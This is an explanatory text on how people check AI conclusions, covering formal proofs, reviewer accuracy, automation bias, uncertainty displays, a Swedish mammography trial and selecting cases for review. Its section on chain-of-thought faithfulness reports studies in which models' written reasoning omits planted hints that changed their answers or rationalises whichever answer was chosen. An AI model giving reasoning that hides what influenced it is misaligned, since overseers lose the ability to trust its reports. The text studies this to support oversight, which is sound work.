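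The files for L2 and L30 also passed, because they matched the written questions and the defect was in the questions. An audit of this kind compares two texts, so it can't detect when both differ from what a mathematician had in mind. It also depends on the judgement of language models, which, unlike a proof, can be trusted only on its track record. Still, a formal proof leaves people much less to check, because an expert has to understand only the statement, its definitions and any assumptions, while the kernel checks the thousands of lines of proof.

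Formal proofs would be especially useful when results arrive faster than people can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

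A proof checker can catch a sign error within a proof. Khaitan and colleagues found one in a source's formula while translating one of their proofs into Lean. For the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, readers must check the argument themselves or rely on the model's record. The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the total, but they include only errors that someone noticed within a day, so they don't show how many remain.

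### Proofs about software

Computer programs are also precise enough that people can prove how they behave, which is called formal verification. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. An input of 100 bytes can take about $10^{241}$ different values, so even 30 billion tests cover almost none of them. Proofs are especially valuable in security, because an attacker looks for the one input that causes a failure, and a low average error rate offers little protection.

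Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that in a joint project with Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs.

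Such a proof covers only the property and conditions in its statement. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or whether a program's answers are right. Similarly, a lender could prove that its software always returns a probability between 0 and 1 even if every probability is wrong.

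### What can be checked in a diagnosis or a loan

No proof can show that a patient has pneumonia or that an applicant will default, because the facts in a medical record or loan file don't guarantee the conclusion. Someone could prove in Lean that if the lender's figures are right and a borrower with a missed payment resembles earlier borrowers, she has a 17% chance of default. But a sceptic would question those two assumptions, and only observation can support them.

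Some of these questions are answered later. A biopsy may confirm a tumour, and when a loan falls due, the lender sees whether the borrower repaid. But the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If it turns away the 115 borrowers with missed payments from the earlier example, its track record will be missing outcomes for the group it judged risky.

People can still check many of the parts from which a conclusion is built.

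| Part | How to check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Open the cited medical guideline and find the passage | Whether the guideline suits this patient |
| Data | Compare the recorded income with the tax return | Whether the file lacks other relevant facts |
| Arithmetic | Add up the applicant's monthly debts again | Whether the total is a good guide to her risk |
| Rules | Compare the decision with the lender's written policy | Whether the policy is a good one |

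Formal verification can add guarantees about the model's behaviour. A lender might want proof that a higher income never lowers anyone's credit score. The model $3x_1 - x_2$ from the previous section would fail this test, because each extra €1,000 on an applicant's payslips lowers her score by a point if her tax return stays the same. Such a proof would rule out one kind of absurd decision, but it wouldn't show that the remaining decisions are right.

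Checking the data can change a conclusion more than examining the model would. In the lender's records with clerical errors, a recorded missed payment implied a 13% chance of default. Suppose the applicant disputes the entry and the lender asks the office that collected the payments. Her risk rises to 17% if the office confirms that she missed one, and falls to 3.4% if it finds that she paid on time. The lender can establish this without knowing how the model works.

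## How well people check what machines conclude

Organisations often have a person review a system's conclusions before anyone acts on them. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. If the reviewer corrects 15 of its 50 errors (30%) but wrongly overturns 19 of its 950 correct answers (2%), accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%.

### When a reviewer helps

If a system has accuracy $a$, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $w$ of its correct answers, the final accuracy is

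$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,w.$$

Review therefore raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,w, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

For a system that is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so to raise accuracy the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one. Our reviewer is only 15 times as likely. This reviewer breaks even when the system's accuracy is $c/(c+w)$, or about 93.8%, and would raise the accuracy of an 80% system to 84.4% but lower that of a 99% system to 97.3%. A reviewer who improved an old system's accuracy can therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade.

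Accuracy counts all errors equally. If the 15 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 19 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, the review would be clearly worthwhile. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the review is worthwhile if a corrected error would have done at least 1.27 times (19/15) as much harm as a new one.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives a more general condition of this kind: the gains from people's corrections must outweigh the losses from their disagreements with the AI. In four medical settings, including MRI scans and heart recordings, the AI was more accurate than people working unaided, and people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. To improve on an accurate system, an expert must recognise the particular cases in which it is wrong.

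### Automation bias

The share of errors that a reviewer corrects isn't fixed, because seeing the machine's answer changes what the reviewer notices. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). For each one, they saw a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

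| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than this, and no patient's health depended on the ratings, so the table doesn't show how large the effect is in hospitals. It also compares wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with no suggestion, so part of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped.

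In a smaller study, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without it, but only 39% when they read with it. Testing reviewers without a system's output can therefore greatly overstate how many of its errors they will catch when they use it, though the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with unusually many AI errors.

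Doctors follow bad human advice too. The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't test whether they would have done even worse without the course.

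Relying on AI may also weaken the skills people need to check it. At four Polish centres, specialists examining the bowel without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine there, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

### People and AI together

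In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarises it, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. If people were more accurate than the AI, the combination usually beat both, but if the AI was more accurate, adding people usually made the result worse. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

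*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The combination was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone, so whether it is a failure depends on which of them it replaces. A hospital that must have a doctor make the decision benefits from the AI, even though the AI would do better by itself.

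Many experiments can't show whether people improve on an AI, because they never test the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically, lists this as a limitation of its results.

A later trial by Goh and colleagues did test the AI alone. In it, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although GPT-4 alone scored 92%, access to it gave the physicians almost no benefit.

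Sánchez suggests that the cause may be the effort checking takes. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial didn't test this explanation, but a later study of court files is consistent with it. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default if the papers meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked these requirements with or without an assistant that cited passages in the file. A reviewer who doubted the assistant about an address, for example, could open the cited page and read it. With the assistant, reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they were also significantly faster for most requirements.

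### Showing people the uncertainty

Developers could warn reviewers about doubtful answers by displaying the AI's uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways to display it. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer that a language model had written in advance, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

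The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each step. The last group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words to which the model had assigned lower probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
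|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Since half of the answers were wrong, the two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out, and it stayed about the same.

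The step-by-step diagram made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. A separate analysis in the paper gives lower click rates for the diagram group, so the size of the drop in clicks is unclear. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. But the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so it couldn't independently confirm it. Showing one percentage for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the model or checked its answers.

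None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The questions may have been too hard for checking to help much. One participant reported carefully verifying answers by web search and feeling very confident, but got half of them wrong. The percentages were also uncalibrated, and better-calibrated ones might have helped more. Because the displays differed in both their design and how they estimated uncertainty, we can't tell from the experiment whether the level of detail caused the differences in results.

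Whether people's checking improves accuracy depends on how often the system is right. Participants without a display rejected 48% of the AI's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, which raised accuracy from the AI's 50% to about 66%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, rejecting its answers at the same rates would lower accuracy to 81%. People would probably overrule such a system less often once they knew its record, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

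Showing people how unsure a program is has worked better in a task where they can see the right answer. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, had 120 people correct the boxes that a program had drawn around cars and other objects in street images. Half of them saw the edges of each box coloured from blue to red to show how unsure the program was of each edge's position. The program's own boxes overlapped with carefully drawn reference boxes by 86.9% on average. People raised this to 88.3% without the colours and 89.0% with them, so the improvement was about 50% larger with the colours. People who saw the colours were also 7.2% faster, although the evidence for this is weaker.

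The colours helped because, without them, participants tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the most uncertain ones alone. The colours reversed this pattern. Participants could check a red edge by looking at where the car ended, but looking at a red word in a medical answer doesn't tell someone whether it is true.

### When explanations improve decisions

An explanation could also help a reviewer to spot errors. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, analysed this with decision theory. Let $R_X$ be the best average score that anyone could achieve by using all the features $X$, and $R_\varnothing$ the best score without looking at the case at all. The most that an explanation could add to a decision made without looking at the case is

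$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing.$$

If $\Delta$ is small, no explanation will help much. They also proved that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it contains no new information. So such explanations can improve decisions only where people make poor use of the information they have. A note that a missed payment raised the risk, for example, helps only a loan officer who overlooked the payment or misjudged its importance.

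Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, and their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain $\Delta$. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, which most readers can do without help. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points.

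But in the hotel study, highlighting *random* words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Because the margins of error overlap, much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer reading. An experiment that compares a good explanation only with no explanation can't separate these effects.

### A screening trial that could check its answers

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomized trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support.

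The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

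| | AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with no more false alarms, and in an earlier analysis their reading workload was 44% lower. The drop in interval cancers, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, could be due to chance, because the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result just meets their standard for being no worse.

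Doctors can confirm or rule out a suspected cancer with a biopsy. Missed cancers are harder to find because doctors don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. But many missed cancers grow until they cause symptoms, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. Random assignment made the groups comparable. Doctors and researchers could make these checks without understanding how the AI calculated its scores.

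Two years of follow-up may be too short to settle every question. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found later. At face value, these figures mean that most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Some were probably slow-growing cancers that doctors will now treat earlier, and others may never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

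The trial also compared radiologists using AI with radiologists without it, so it doesn't show whether they improved on the AI's judgement. It covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, with fairly experienced readers. Other systems may need adjusting before they are used. When 12 British sites tried Google's mammography system, its developers had to reset the threshold because the new data differed from the old, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

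### Whether written reasoning is a faithful record

A reviewer can look for a language model's errors by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works best if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it mentions the factors that influenced the answer.

Early results were discouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which reordering the options of multiple-choice questions cut models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and gave plausible reasons for whichever answer had been chosen.

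Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a hint.

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and run. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the model's size. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but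 only 35.5% of the time when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier.

The rates at which models acknowledge hints depend heavily on the details of the test and on who judges the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the previous one, probably in part because Young used more obvious hints. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% when one language model judged its reasoning and 98.9% when a combination of keyword rules and three other models did. Comparisons between models in the same test are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

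Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Suppose a hint influences 30% of a model's answers, and the model's reasoning never cites the hint as an influence when it wasn't one. If the reasoning cites the hint for 70% of the answers it influenced, an answer whose reasoning doesn't cite it still has an 11% chance of having been influenced. If the reasoning cites it for only 25% of them, that chance is 24%, not much lower than the 30% before anyone read the reasoning. Reasoning that cites the hint is therefore good evidence that the hint influenced the answer, but reasoning that doesn't cite it may be very weak evidence that the hint had no influence.

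Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with an argument each time. Reasoning seems more trustworthy when a model can't solve the problem without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also a study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

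Unfaithful reasoning can still help a reviewer. If a model writes out a calculation, anyone can check each line, and a valid calculation supports its result even if the model reached it in some other way. A reviewer can't check a judgement such as "the applicant seems unreliable" this way, and needs to know what the model based it on.

### Choosing which cases to review

Few organisations can review every prediction a model makes, so they have to choose which ones to check. The simplest rule, as in selective prediction, is to send a person the cases in which the model has low confidence. But this rule may miss cases where the model is confident and equally accurate models would predict a different outcome, a problem known as predictive multiplicity.

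Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use this disagreement to choose cases. They train an ensemble and keep the models whose error rates are within three percentage points of the best. For a yes-or-no question about a case $x$, they calculate

$$\text{consistency} = \left|\,\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\,\right| - \bar v(x),$$

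where $\bar f(x)$ is the models' average probability of "yes" and $\bar v(x)$ is how much a model's probability changes, on average, when the input changes slightly. A case with a score below a chosen threshold goes to a person.

Suppose three models give probabilities of 95%, 90% and 10%, and small changes to the input move each by 5 points. The average probability is 65%, so the score is $0.15 - 0.05 = 0.10$. This is below the threshold of 0.25, so a person reviews the case. The first model alone would have scored $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$, and no one would have reviewed the case.

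In one test, language models judged whether two sentences mean the same thing. About 40% of the errors escaped review with one model, 25% with three, and about 15% with 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models, a manageable number for many organisations. The remaining errors are mostly cases where the models all agree on the wrong answer.

These figures assume that reviewers always give the right answer. Suppose instead that they perform like the reviewer from the start of this section, who corrects 30% of errors and changes 2% of correct answers to wrong ones. The 100 models together were wrong in about 17.4% of cases, and Banerjee and colleagues allowed the share of cases sent to people to exceed that error rate by up to 15 percentage points. People would therefore review at most 324 of every 1,000 cases, which would contain about 148 of the 174 errors.

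| Who reviews what | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 82.6% |
| Our reviewer, all 1,000 cases | 86.2% |
| Our reviewer, the 324 selected cases | 86.7% |
| A perfect reviewer, the 324 selected cases | 97.4% |

Our reviewer does slightly better checking a third of the cases than checking all of them, because there are fewer correct answers to make wrong. But choosing the right cases can't make up for a reviewer who misses most of the errors in them, as the large gap between the last two rows shows. The selected cases may also be harder for people than average, and our reviewer would then correct fewer than 30% of the errors.

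The other 676 cases would still contain about 26 errors, which reviewing the selected cases would not reveal. To estimate how many errors it misses, an organisation also has to check a random sample of the remaining cases. A sample of 100 would contain about four errors.
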